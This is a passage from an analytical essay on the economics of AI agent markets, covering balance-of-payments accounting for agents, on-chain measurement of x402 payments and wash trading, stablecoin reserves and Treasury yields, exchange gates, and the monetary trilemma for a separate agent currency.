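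The boundary that Tomašev and colleagues propose would cover more than money, which is their answer to the objection that they are watching the wrong place. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes quotas on computing power for agents whose abilities suddenly grow, charges for agents that use a disproportionate amount of it, and extra checks on any group that accumulates too much computing power. These rules could restrain agents inside the market. But the laboratory also competes for processors with firms that run AI outside the market, so a limit would protect the laboratory only if it covered those firms too. Such a limit would be an ordinary tax or regulation on computing, which doesn't require a separate agent market.

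They can also reply that a boundary is mainly meant to stop sudden crashes, and is worth having even if it does nothing about rents or wages. For lost jobs, Tomašev and colleagues themselves recommend retraining, unemployment insurance and negative income taxes, which top up low earnings. It is reasonable to use different policies for different problems, but a boundary would leave people exposed to the slower effects of agent trade unless governments also adopted those other policies.

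### The facts in dispute

The choice between these views depends on the answers to nine questions:

1. How much value passes between agent markets and human markets, and how fast is it growing? While the amount is negligible, a crash among agents can do little harm outside, and a boundary can forfeit little.
2. Can owners turn agent balances into ordinary money quickly and in large amounts? If they can't, a run of withdrawals is unlikely to spread a crash.
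3. Can a separate agent currency hold its value and remain useful while still insulating people? The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues relies on this more than on anything else.
4. Does arbitrage pull prices on the two sides together even where the rules restrict conversion?
5. Do prices set by agents move the prices of shares, commodities and other real assets?
6. When agents make or lose money, how much do their owners change their spending, or sell other things they own?
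7. How much does trade between agents add to the cost of computing power and electricity for everyone else? The second case is much weaker if the answer is close to nothing.
8. Do agents that trade with each other take more business from human producers than equally capable AI systems working alone?
9. How much useful trade would a full set of boundary rules prevent? If owners could avoid most of the cost by converting money in bulk, the case for open trade would lose much of its force.

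## How much value crosses the boundary

One way to measure the value that passes between agent markets and human markets is to treat the agents as a foreign country. A country's balance of payments records what its residents sold to foreigners, bought from them, paid them and received from them over a period such as a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) publishes the rules for compiling it. The IMF released the seventh edition of its manual, BPM7, in March 2025 and recommends that countries adopt it in 2029 or 2030.

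### Accounts for the report market

Suppose the report market grows until its agents sell $100 million of services a year to people and ordinary firms. The agents buy $60 million of computing from cloud companies, pay their owners $30 million and keep the remaining $10 million in stablecoins.

The current account records trade in goods and services, income such as profits and interest, and gifts. The agents took in $100 million and paid out $90 million, so their current account has a surplus of $10 million.

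The financial account records changes in what a country's residents own and owe abroad. A dollar stablecoin is a claim on its issuer, a company in the human economy, so the agents' foreign assets have grown by $10 million.

The capital account covers rarer items, such as forgiven debts and purchases of assets that nobody produced and that are not financial claims. The report market had no such items this year.

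The accounts balance because each transaction appears in them twice. When an agent sells a $300 forecast abroad, its country's exports and stablecoin holdings both rise by $300. When it rents $50 of processor time from abroad, imports rise by $50 and the holdings fall by $50. Over the year, sales add $100 million to the holdings, while spending and profits paid out subtract $90 million. The net increase of $10 million equals the current account balance. In general, the current account plus the capital account equals the financial account.

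The accounts would look different if the agents had saved in something other than stablecoins. The IMF's *Crypto Assets Compilation Guide* (2026), a draft for consultation, applies BPM7 to each kind of token. It classes stablecoins that give a claim on their issuer as "currency and deposits", alongside bank balances, and puts them in the financial account. Bitcoin and "algorithmic" stablecoins, which rely on a program to hold their value, give no claim on anyone. The guide classes both as nonproduced nonfinancial assets and puts purchases of them in the capital account.

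| Agents' accounts, $ millions | Savings in stablecoins | Savings in bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Services sold to people | +100 | +100 |
| Computing bought | −60 | −60 |
| Profit paid to owners | −30 | −30 |
| **Current account** | **+10** | **+10** |
| **Capital account** | **0** | **−10** |
| **Financial account** | **+10** | **0** |

If the agents' owners all want their money at once, the stablecoin issuer must pay them $10 million from its reserves. Bitcoin has no issuer that owes its holders dollars, so a holder can get dollars only by finding a buyer.

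If the report market's operator issued its own credits as tokens on a blockchain and owed their holders something in return, the IMF would put them in a different class, debt securities, because they work as money only on one platform.

### What the accounts leave out

In this example, $100 million crossed the boundary inward and $90 million outward, for a total of $190 million, but the surplus was only $10 million. The surplus would be the same if the agents sold $1 billion of services and paid out $990 million. According to the IMF's *Financial Account*, a draft chapter of BPM7, a small net value often results from large gross flows. Gross figures are therefore a better measure of how much the two economies depend on each other.

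Trade among the agents doesn't appear in a balance of payments, which covers only a country's transactions with the rest of the world. When the writing agent pays the data agent in dollar stablecoins, a claim on a foreign company changes hands, but the IMF leaves such transactions out when both parties are in the same country, as these agents are. If the writing agent hired a broker, which hired a manager, which hired the data agent, there would be more payments, but the furniture chain would still pay $300 for its forecast. High turnover may therefore show that agents divide their work finely, but it isn't evidence that people have more money at stake.

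The accounts also leave out most of the agents' effect on prices. Suppose human customers spend $2 billion a year on the same kind of computing, and the agents' demand raises its price by 3%. People then pay $60 million more, as much as the agents' whole computing bill. The agents' balance of payments would show none of it, because the university laboratory and the cloud company are both on the human side. If the agents saved in bitcoin and its price halved, their loss of $5 million wouldn't appear either. Statisticians record such changes in value in a separate account, as the IMF's *Overview of the Integrated Framework* explains.

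Information and lost work leave even less trace. A timber trader who buys because the price of shipping data has jumped pays the agents nothing. If the furniture chain used to pay an analyst $900 for each forecast and now pays the agents $300, the accounts show the $300 but not the $900 the analyst lost or the $600 the chain saved.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. In draft text for the 2025 System of National Accounts, the rulebook for measuring a whole economy, the IMF and its partner organisations explain why they assign no monetary value to harms such as pollution. The people affected never agreed to a price, so there is no reason to expect that they and the polluter would value the harm equally. A complete balance of payments for agents would therefore measure only the channels that involve payments, and measuring the rest would require other evidence.

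### Why official statistics can't fill in the table

No statistical office could draw up these accounts today, because AI agents don't count as residents of any country. Statistical offices build their accounts from institutional units, such as households, companies and governments. The UN Statistics Division defines an institutional unit as an entity that can own assets, incur liabilities and take part in economic activity "in its own right". An AI agent that spends its owner's money doesn't meet this definition.

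Statisticians already have a rule for human agents who buy on someone else's behalf. The draft text by the IMF and its partners attributes these purchases to whoever bears the expense, and the agent's accounts show only its fee. Under this rule, if an AI agent buys a forecast for the furniture chain, the chain is counted as the buyer. The sale is recorded as ordinary domestic trade if the research company is in the same country, or as an ordinary import of services if it is abroad, with nothing to show that software arranged it.

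The $10 million that the agents saved would also belong to their owners. When a foreign subsidiary keeps part of its profit, statisticians record that part as paid to the parent company and then reinvested. By that rule, the agents' owners earned $40 million instead of $30 million, and the current account surplus disappears. The agents still hold $10 million more in stablecoins, but they owe their owners $10 million more, so the financial account is zero too.

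Blockchain records are public, but they don't solve the problem. The IMF's guide points out that they don't show where the holder of an address lives, or whether the holder is a household, a bank or a government. They also don't show whether the holder is using an AI agent.

### Counting payments over x402

Most of the evidence on how much agents trade comes from the payment protocol x402. It is the only one of the four main standards for agent payments whose full volume is visible on public blockchains, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs.

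x402 payments carry no label identifying them as such. On the blockchain Base, Ling and colleagues looked for transfers of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, in which the payer had signed an authorization and somebody else had submitted it. Shops and trading platforms use the same method, so the researchers kept only payments submitted by 30 known x402 intermediaries, called facilitators. These payments totaled $44.1 million over 280 days. The total would have been $772 million if they had counted every signed authorization, and $42.3 billion if they had counted everything the submitting addresses ever sent.

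The choice of counting rule explains some startling headlines. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts signed authorizations on five blockchains in August 2026. About 88% of that money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains, an activity unrelated to AI agents.

Ling and colleagues then had to separate trade from wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or in a circle to make activity look larger than it is. On a stock exchange, investigators look for robotic timing or identical amounts. These clues don't work well here, because a real agent is also a program and may well pay the same tenth of a cent a thousand times. The researchers instead traced where each wallet got its money and whether the payments ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that the same source had funded. They sorted the payments as follows:

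| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a fully closed loop | 21% | 54% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group | 64% | 17% |
| Outside any group the researchers could identify | 15% | 29% |

Much of the circular trade came from a few sources. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of one another. Another operator's 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address. The payments totaled $415,765, and the address sent $408,848 of that back to the wallets' original funder. So the operator spent less than $7,000 on almost a quarter of all the payments in the study. The researchers don't count these payments as trade between independent parties, but they don't call them wash trading either, because a little money left the group and the payments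 might have been for a real service.

Operators have a reason to do this because public rankings list x402 services by the number of payments they complete. Little stops them, since the facilitators usually pay the blockchain's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Activity saw its largest lasting drop when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026. Some of the large fleets of wallets shut down around the same time, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

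The range for genuine trade, $188,000 to $20.3 million, comes from this sorting. The upper figure includes everything the researchers couldn't prove was circular. The lower one includes only money that left its group and reached a seller in the main public catalogue of x402 services. The catalogue had 25,163 listings on Base, but they led to only 811 separate recipients, and 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more.

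The true figure is probably well below the upper one. A statistical model classified 88% of the payers outside any identified group as behaving like manufactured ones. However, the researchers trained it on human judgements about which payers looked genuine, and people may mistake a real agent for a script. The 88% is also a share of payers, and a few genuine ones could account for much of the money.

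Ling and colleagues also found that payers at advertised services were much more active at some hours of the day than at others, whereas the circular payers ran at nearly the same rate around the clock. The advertised services' customers may therefore be mostly agents working on people's requests. The study found very little overlap between buyers and sellers. The writing agent in the report market is both, since it sells forecasts and buys data. An agent could hide this by using one wallet to earn and another to spend, but this evidence suggests that long chains of agents hiring agents are still rare.

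### From 138 million payments to a few thousand dollars a month

Hodge started with a wider set of payments, worth $52.7 million, made on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money remained. Ling and colleagues used a different method on a narrower set of payments and also discarded about half.

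Hodge then asked how much of the remaining $25.6 million came from AI agents, since any simple script can use x402. In his looser test, a payer might be an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. In the stricter test, it also had to keep making such payments for months, and either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller. The looser test gave 7.5% of the money, or about $1.9 million, and the stricter one 0.6%, or about $150,000. Hodge puts the agents' spending in 2026 at $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

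Both tests can miss real agents. As Hodge acknowledges, an agent that always buys from the same service at a fixed price looks like a script. The dollar limit is a more serious problem for measuring large purchases. If the furniture chain's agent bought only $300 forecasts, it would fail both tests.

The registry is also a poor guide. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it on three blockchains and found that most entries were placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid description and at least one working service.

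Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, offer a more recent snapshot, covering 30 days on Base to early August 2026. Set side by side, the main counts of x402 are:

| Source | Payments | Total value | Value after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | 138 million | – | – |
| Ling and colleagues | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million between independent parties |
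| Visa, to April 2026 | 109.6 million | – | $15.0 million without known wash trades and tests |
| Hodge | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million in likely commerce, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million from likely agents |
| Jin and colleagues, 30 days | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | – |

Chainalysis's 138 million is a cumulative count of payments on Base, so it is consistent with the much smaller dollar figures. It nearly matches the count by Ling and colleagues, although the two can't be using exactly the same rule and dates. Most of the payments are tiny, and 137 million of them came to only $44.1 million. More than half of that money returned to where it started, and much of the rest stayed within linked groups of wallets or went to recipients nobody can identify. Only part of what remains came from AI agents.

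It is a mistake to treat the number of payments as a measure of trade. The data company Dune classifies these payments as commerce between businesses in its public dataset, *Agentic payments*, and rates its confidence as "high". Press reports can make the same mistake. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million in a news report, about $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wash trades.

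### Whether the trade is too small to matter

If agents spend less than $11,000 a month over x402, a complete collapse of that trade would do no visible harm to the human economy. Even the highest estimate of genuine trade on Base, $20.3 million over nine months, is trivial for any sizeable economy. On these figures, a boundary around x402 would currently prevent very little harm to people.

Levine, who invests in cryptocurrency companies, replies that the firms building this infrastructure are betting on what happens "when agents become the default buyer", not on today's volume. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, told Grigera Naón that growth is likely to be exponential, because each new buyer or seller makes the network more useful to the others. Chainalysis found that new wallets now make their first payment a median of 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in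 late 2025. About 90% of active wallets receive more money within a month.

These figures are consistent with growing use, but wallets set up for wash trading would produce them too, because their operator also funds them and uses them immediately. The number of separate buyers is better evidence. Ling and colleagues counted 175,234 payers in October 2025, many of them drawn by the launch of a speculative token, and 14,581 in January 2026. Jin and colleagues found 16,892 in the 30 days to early August. The two groups used different lists of facilitators, so the comparison is rough, but the counts don't look like exponential growth.

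The number of payments recovered in the summer, but Ling and colleagues trace a jump in June to a single payer and a single recipient. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to one address in 52 days, about 250,000 a day. Hodge reports that the number of likely agents peaked in the middle of the year and then fell.

Some sellers show signs of lasting business. Bitquery found that about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 Base sellers with ten or more payments in July made a sale in August, compared with about one in twenty of those with fewer than ten. Growth in this small group would be better evidence of a real market than a hundred million more payments overall.

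Growth could still make the present figures irrelevant soon. To reach the report market's $100 million a year, spending by likely agents would have to double about ten times. That would take two and a half years if spending doubled every three months, and a decade if it doubled every year. The record is too short and too full of wash trading to say which is more likely, so it makes sense to keep measuring and to prepare rules before they are needed, but not yet to impose rules that would block much useful trade.

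An agent market's small size also limits some risks to human markets more than others. A run of withdrawals can't take out more than the agents hold, but a misleading price can spread from a market with hardly any trade if enough people outside it act on that price.

### Payments that leave no public record

The deals in Anthropic's week-long office market totaled just over $4,000, close to what the likely agents Hodge identified spend in a month on three blockchains. None of the office deals appear in the x402 data because Anthropic settled them with gift cards, so blockchain totals could miss a lot of agent trade.

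The largest gap is probably card payments, which agents tend to use when they buy something for a person, such as a flight. One flight can cost as much as tens of thousands of x402 payments combined, so even a small number of these purchases could be worth more than all agent payments on the blockchain. But they seem to be rare, judging by the about 500 Uber Eats orders that outside agents placed in one week.

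Newer payment systems have added little so far. The Machine Payments Protocol, built by the payments companies Stripe and Tempo, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in the spring of 2026, according to Visa.

Much of the report market would be invisible too. If the operator kept the credit balances in its own database, the writing agent's payments for data and code wouldn't appear on any blockchain. The furniture chain would probably pay its $300 by card or invoice. The research company would get a monthly bill from the cloud company, as it does for its other computing. An analyst who looked only at x402 could conclude that the market didn't exist, even with $190 million a year crossing its boundary.

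A large firm may also run many agents that pass work to one another. If the furniture chain built its own data, programming and writing agents, they could exchange thousands of tasks a day without payment, or for internal credits that never leave the company's books. Because the agents would share an owner, this wouldn't be trade between separate parties. But they would still use processors and might replace the outside analyst, and these effects would appear only in the chain's cloud bill and payroll.

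## Converting agent balances into ordinary money

An owner who puts money into an agent's wallet is also lending it to somebody. Nearly all x402 payments use the stablecoin USDC. The research company sends $1,000 from its bank account to Circle, the issuer, which creates 1,000 tokens for the writing agent. Circle invests the money in reserves so that it can repay whoever ends up holding the tokens. Part goes into Treasury bills, which are loans to the US government for a year or less, and the rest into bank deposits and other short-term assets. In late 2025 Circle held about 32% of its reserves in bills, and Tether, the largest issuer, held about 63%, according to *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* (Ahmed and Aldasoro, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements study. About $320 of the $1,000 therefore ends up in government debt.

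When an agent spends 40 of Circle's dollar tokens on shipping data, Circle's reserves don't change, because it owes the same $40 to a different holder. The tokens could pass through a hundred agents without Circle buying or selling any Treasury bills. Its reserves shrink only when a holder redeems tokens, which means returning them to Circle for dollars. Circle destroys the tokens and pays from its cash, or waits for a bill to mature. If many holders redeem at once, it may have to sell bills early. A holder can also sell tokens to someone else, which doesn't change the reserves.

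The report market's credits may be less secure. If the operator has spent the owners' dollars on staff and machines, it can pay owners who want to leave only from its other income or from what new owners pay in.

### Bank deposits and runs

When the research company buys its tokens, its bank loses a $1,000 deposit. Most of the money stays in the banking system, since Circle and the investors who sell it bills also have bank accounts, but the company's own bank still has to replace the deposit. crypto.news' *OCC unveils GENIUS Act rulebook for U.S. payment stablecoins* reports that US banking groups worry about customers moving deposits into products that pay a yield on stablecoins. Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, replied that any material outflow would be visible and wouldn't happen overnight. Agents that hold only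 enough for the day's purchases would move much less money out of banks than savers looking for interest would.

Trouble at a bank can also affect agents' balances. USDC fell below a dollar in March 2023 after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which held some of Circle's reserves. The OCC has since proposed that issuers keep no more than 40% of their exposure with any one institution, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

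In a run, many holders try to redeem before the money runs out. The GENIUS Act, the US law on stablecoins, limits the Treasury securities in an issuer's reserves to those maturing within 93 days. If an issuer spread its bills evenly over that period, about 7.5% of them would mature each week. If a week's withdrawals exceeded the proceeds from those bills plus the issuer's cash, it would have to sell other bills at whatever price it could get. Ahmed and Aldasoro point out that issuers, unlike banks, can't get emergency loans from the Federal Reserve.

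### The effect on government borrowing

Ahmed and Aldasoro estimated how stablecoin purchases affect the yield on three-month Treasury bills, which is the annual interest rate an investor earns on them. Using daily data from January 2021 to March 2025, they calculated how much the combined market value of six stablecoins pegged to the dollar changed over five trading days. A simple comparison of these changes with yields would be misleading, because interest rates also affect demand for stablecoins and economic news can affect both. That comparison gave an effect as large as a quarter-point interest rate cut by the Federal Reserve.

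Ahmed and Aldasoro therefore looked for changes in stablecoin demand that came from outside the bond market. When cryptocurrency prices rise sharply, traders buy stablecoins to trade with. The researchers took an index of cryptocurrency prices and removed the part they could predict from share prices, gold, oil, the dollar and other financial indicators. They assumed that the remainder could affect Treasury bills only through stablecoin purchases, and used it to isolate the effect of those purchases. They also controlled for money market fund flows, sales of new bills and surprise decisions by the Federal Reserve.

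An unusually large inflow for the period, $3.5 billion over five days, lowered the yield on three-month Treasury bills by about 2.5 basis points within ten days and 3.5 within twenty. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a fall of three saves the government about $75 on a three-month loan of $1 million. The effect was 5 to 8 basis points when bills were scarce, as in standoffs over the US debt ceiling, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when they were plentiful. Yields on longer-term debt barely moved.

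These effects are large for the amount of money involved. Studies of the Federal Reserve's bond-buying found that $100 billion of purchases lowered long-term yields by 5 to 15 basis points, which is at most a fifth as much per dollar. But the market for short-term bills is narrower, and other research on short-term lending has found effects similar in size to those of stablecoins. The stablecoin estimates would be wrong if cryptocurrency booms affected bills in some other way, such as by changing investors' appetite for risk.

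It isn't clear whether withdrawals affect yields more than purchases do. The May 2025 summary of *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* reported that outflows raised yields by 6 to 8 basis points, two to three times the effect of inflows. That estimate was imprecise, and the February 2026 revision leaves it out. Ahmed and Aldasoro still think outflows may have the larger effect under stress, because an issuer can choose when to invest new money but must pay holders promptly when they redeem. Their data come mostly from years when stablecoins were growing, so they provide little evidence about a severe run.

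### How far agents are from moving yields

At Hodge's upper estimate of $11,000 a month, agents would need about 26,500 years to spend $3.5 billion through x402. All the x402 payments he counted, most of which did not come from agents, total 1.5% of that sum.

Rapid growth in spending wouldn't necessarily change this, because reserves depend on how much agents hold, and agents that spend money soon after receiving it can hold small balances. If each dollar stayed in a wallet for one day, agents could spend $100 billion a year while holding only about $274 million. A withdrawal of a tenth of their balances would reach $3.5 billion only if they held $35 billion, or about half of all the USDC in existence in November 2026.

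The effect on demand for Treasury bills also depends on where the money comes from. An owner who moves cash out of a money market fund that already holds Treasury bills adds little to demand for them. A foreign owner who swaps local money for dollar tokens may add more, and Ferrari Minesso and Siena study this link between global payments and US government debt in *Private money and public debt*. Ahmed and Aldasoro calculate that if stablecoins grew to $2 trillion and all the growth were new demand for bills, an equally unusual week would bring in $11 billion and lower yields by about 8 to 11 basis points.

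Withdrawals on the scale they studied happened in the autumn of 2026. Daodu (2026) reports in *Stablecoin Supply Is Shrinking at the Fastest Pace Since June 2022* that the supply of stablecoins fell from $304.3 billion to $289.4 billion in the month to 12 November. About $4.6 billion of that fall came in the last week. If outflows move yields as much as inflows do, that week alone would have raised the three-month yield by roughly 3 to 5 basis points, or by much less if bills were plentiful.

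Agents contributed almost nothing to the fall. PYMNTS's *Crypto Traders Cash Out Stablecoins as Bitcoin Hits 4-Month Low* (2026) attributes it largely to cryptocurrency traders, and a month of likely agent spending is less than a millionth of the amount. For now, a run by those traders poses a greater risk to agents' balances than agents pose to the market for government debt.

### Bought balances and equal endowments

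Conversion also affects fairness inside an agent market. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency, so that their agents can bid with equal power for shared resources such as processor time, private datasets and priority in a queue. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody would prefer another person's share, including any leftover money, to their own. A user who cares a lot about speed can still outbid others for it, but then has less to spend elsewhere.

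Suppose ten users get 100 credits each and spend them all on 100 hours of processor time. An hour costs 10 credits, and everyone gets 10 hours. Now one user buys another 900 credits at $1 each, which gives her ten times the bidding power of anyone else. The users now spend 1,900 credits on the same 100 hours, so the price rises to 19 credits. She gets about 53 hours and the others get about five each, although they have as many credits as before and their agents bid just as well.

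The others were free to give up $900 as she did, but that is a good defence only if they all had $900 to spare. Dworkin's auction starts with people who have equal resources overall, whereas equal grants of credits don't remove differences in ordinary wealth. The operator could share her $900 among the other nine users, and some might happily take $100 for five lost hours, but this compensation still wouldn't give them equal bargaining power.

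Even if the operator refuses to sell credits, users may still be able to buy them from each other. Suppose ten users each have 100 credits to bid for 100 hours of a shared resource. One user could offer the other nine $100 each for their credits, and if they all accepted, she would hold all 1,000 credits and get all 100 hours. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that higher bids might need extra approval, which could catch one bid of 1,000 credits but not ten bids of 100 from different accounts. The operator could instead issue separate credits that users can spend only on shared resources and can't pass to each other. She would then have to pay the others to bid for her and hand over their hours, which is harder to arrange and easier to spot.

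### Gates at the exchange point

A gate is a rule on exchanging agent balances for ordinary money. Equal endowments need a gate on money coming in, whereas protection against a run needs one on money going out. Tomašev and colleagues say that some human oversight of exchanges may be necessary, but there are other options:

| Gate | What it can stop | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each owner | Large withdrawals, or large purchases of bidding power | Use accounts in other people's names |
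| Delay | Sudden demands on reserves | Sell the account for dollars today |
| Fee | Frequent small movements in and out | Swap credits for dollars privately |
| One-way purchase, with no redemption | Any redemption, and so any run on the issuer | Buy reports with credits and sell them for dollars |
| Human approval | Mistakes, theft and unusual transfers | Split a transfer into amounts too small to need approval |

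Regulators already plan to use delays. The OCC's proposed rules would normally give issuers up to two business days to redeem tokens, according to *GENIUS Act*, a summary by the law firm Dechert. If requests passed 10% of an issuer's tokens within 24 hours, the limit would become seven calendar days. Dechert notes that the longer limit would also apply to requests the issuer hadn't yet paid, so holders would gain less by requesting redemption a few hours before everyone else. The OCC could extend the limit further to protect financial stability. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the agency's final rule, which also sets redemption standards, takes effect on 18 January 2027.

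A delay like this would not slow a crash in a small agent market. It would take effect only if holders redeemed about $7 billion of USDC in a day, which is 700 times the $10 million that the report market's agents saved. An operator that wants to slow withdrawals needs its own restriction on them.

Suppose the report market's operator lets each owner withdraw $1,000 a week, and the data agent's owner has 10,000 credits, which would take ten weeks to withdraw. The owner could instead sell the account and its password today for $9,000 to somebody willing to wait. The operator would still pay out only $1,000 a week, so the cap would protect its reserves. But the buyer would now have $9,000 at risk in the agent market. If the credits became worthless the next day, the cap would have shifted the loss from the original owner to the buyer without preventing it.

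Sham services are harder to detect. One owner's agent pays 10,000 credits for a worthless report, and the owner of the agent that sold it sends the first owner $9,500 by bank transfer. The operator sees an ordinary sale. To recognise the swap, it would need to know what the report was worth or see both owners' bank accounts. One-way purchase doesn't prevent this, although it protects the issuer, which never has to pay anyone back.

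Human approval is more practical for exchanges into dollars than for payments. Nobody reviews x402 payments before they go through, and Hodge points out that they are too small and too numerous for controls designed around human spending. Exchanges would be larger and rarer. But if 2,000 owners asked to exchange their balances on the same day, a reviewer who spent three minutes on each request would need 100 hours. In a run, approval would delay exchanges unpredictably, unless the staff began approving requests without reading them.

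### Testing a gate

An operator could test fairly cheaply whether a gate stops owners from cashing out. It could give testers 10,000 credits each and pay them to turn as many as possible into dollars without using the official exchange. If most of them got 95 cents per credit within a day, the gate would be doing little to stop owners. If they got 40 cents after a month of trying, it would deter most owners, though perhaps not professionals.

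Testers may try harder than real owners, so the operator should also watch what owners do. It could tighten the withdrawal cap for a random half of them and compare how much each half spends on datasets, reports and other goods they can resell. If the restricted half withdrew $100,000 less but bought $90,000 more of these goods and resold them outside, most of the money would still get out. The comparison would need to include a bad week in the market, because few owners have reason to look for a way around the cap in calm times.

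## Whether a separate agent currency can insulate: the trilemma

Tomašev and colleagues hope that agents with their own currency could trade at any speed without passing every shock on to people. Governments have wanted national currencies to provide similar protection, but a standard result in economics, called the trilemma or the impossible trinity, limits how much they can get. In the early 1960s, Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming showed that a country can't have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money across its border and an independent monetary policy all at once.

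Monetary policy for an agent currency means deciding how many credits to issue and what holding them earns or costs. The report market's operator might issue more credits to support a kind of research it favours, or charge 1% a month on idle balances to encourage agents to spend them. If the trilemma applies, the operator can do this freely only by giving up a fixed price for credits or restricting their conversion into dollars.

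### Interest parity

The trilemma follows from comparing two ways to lend a dollar for a year. Let *d* be the interest rate on dollar loans and *c* the rate on loans of credits. Let *S* be the number of credits that a dollar buys today, and *S′* the number it will buy in a year. A lender who stays in dollars ends up with 1 + *d* dollars. A lender who converts first gets *S* credits, has *S*(1 + *c*) credits after a year, and changes them back into *S*(1 + *c*)/*S′* dollars. If one route paid more, lenders would crowd into it until the difference disappeared, so

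(1 + *c*) / (1 + *d*) = *S′* / *S*

This condition is called interest parity. If the operator fixes the exchange rate, *S′* equals *S*, so *c* has to equal *d* and the operator can no longer choose the interest rate.

Suppose dollar loans cost 4%, and the operator lends credits at 1% and exchanges them for dollars at a fixed price of $1 each. Anyone could borrow a million credits, redeem them for $1 million and lend the dollars at 4%. A year later they would have $1.04 million, spend $1.01 million of it on credits to repay the loan, and keep $30,000. Borrowers would repeat this until the operator either raised its rate to 4% or ran out of dollars. If the exchange rate could move, the trade would stop being profitable once people expected a dollar to buy about 3% fewer credits a year later.

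Real markets follow parity only loosely, because lenders don't know *S′* in advance and want to be paid for the risk. *Is there a dilemma with the Trilemma?* (Klein and Shambaugh, 2013) gives an example from 2004–05, when the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by about 1.8 percentage points. Countries that pegged their currencies to the dollar and let money move freely raised theirs by an average of 0.9 points, so they lost much, but not all, of their monetary independence. Countries that let their currencies float or restricted capital flows didn't follow in the same way.

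The operator of an agent currency might have less room to set its own interest rate than the issuer of a currency used by people. People accept earning nothing on cash partly because moving money in and out of savings is a nuisance, but an agent can convert between currencies in seconds. If the operator charged 1% a month on balances, agents could avoid the charge by holding dollars and buying credits just before each payment.

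### Fixed price, free conversion

Suppose the operator holds $100 million in reserves against 100 million credits and promises to redeem each credit for $1. If it then grants 50 million new credits to agents doing medical research without adding any dollars, it owes $150 million but still holds only $100 million.

The grant hasn't given other agents any more to trade, so suppose owners still want to hold only 100 million credits in total. They redeem the other 50 million. The number of credits is back where it started, but half the reserves are gone. If the operator tries again, the other half goes too:

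| | Credits, millions | Reserves, $ millions | Reserves per credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | $1.00 |
| After the first grant | 150 | 100 | $0.67 |
| After owners redeem 50 million | 100 | 50 | $0.50 |
| After a second grant | 150 | 50 | $0.33 |
| After owners redeem 50 million more | 100 | 0 | $0.00 |

The operator still owes $100 million at the end and can't redeem any credits. In practice the promise would probably fail much sooner. After the first grant, the operator can pay $1 each for the first 100 million credits that owners present and nothing for the last 50 million, so every owner who realizes this will try to redeem early.

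The operator could back the grant with $50 million of new money, but then it would be giving away dollars. It could back smaller grants with interest on the reserves. At 4%, $100 million in reserves earns $4 million a year, enough to back 4 million new credits if the operator has no other costs.

### Floating credits

If the operator stops promising $1 per credit and lets the price float, it can issue as many credits as it likes without losing reserves. Suppose agents still want to hold $100 million worth of credits. After the grant there are 150 million credits, so each is worth about 67 cents. The research agents gain about $33 million, and the existing holders lose the same amount. An owner with 10,000 credits loses about $3,333.

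The fall also affects anyone whose prices are fixed in credits. The writing agent in the report market pays 40 credits for shipping data and 25 for code. At the new exchange rate, these together cost its owner $43 instead of $65. The owners of the data and programming agents lose the difference unless their agents raise prices.

Owners can reduce their risk by buying credits only when an agent needs them, but someone must always hold each credit. If owners won't, dealers will have to, and they will cover their risk by buying credits for less than they sell them for. A floating rate therefore moves the risk from the issuer's reserves to whoever holds credits when the price falls.

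Some arrangements fall between a fixed rate and a free float. According to *Rounding the corners of the trilemma*, most emerging economies float their currencies but manage them by buying and selling foreign exchange or restricting capital flows. Klein and Shambaugh found that countries with loose pegs had more control over their interest rates than those with tight pegs, but less than those that floated. The report market's operator could let the credit move between, say, 90 cents and $1.10. This would give the operator a little freedom to issue credits and reduce its risk of losing its reserves.

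### What restricting conversion costs

The operator can keep the $1 price and its freedom to issue credits if it limits how many credits owners can redeem. Suppose delays and caps on redemption make a credit worth only 90 cents to a seller's owner, while buyers still pay the operator $1. The sellers now have to charge 72 credits to earn the $65 they used to get for data and code, so each forecast costs the research company $7 more to produce. If the company was making only $5 on each forecast, it stops selling them.

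For countries, such costs may be small. Hélène Rey's *Dilemma not Trilemma* (2013) reviews research on the gains from letting capital move freely. In standard models, the gains are a few tenths of a percent of consumption, and studies of actual countries have found little reliable effect on growth. Rey concludes that nobody should take the gains for granted, though she doesn't rule them out.

Applying this finding to agents would be risky. A country with capital controls can still let its firms pay for imports, and most of what its people buy comes from inside the country. The report market sells all its finished work to outsiders and spends most of its income on outside computing, so a restriction that slowed those payments would do it far more harm. The operator could exempt cloud bills and restrict only savings, but it would then have to check that the bills were real.

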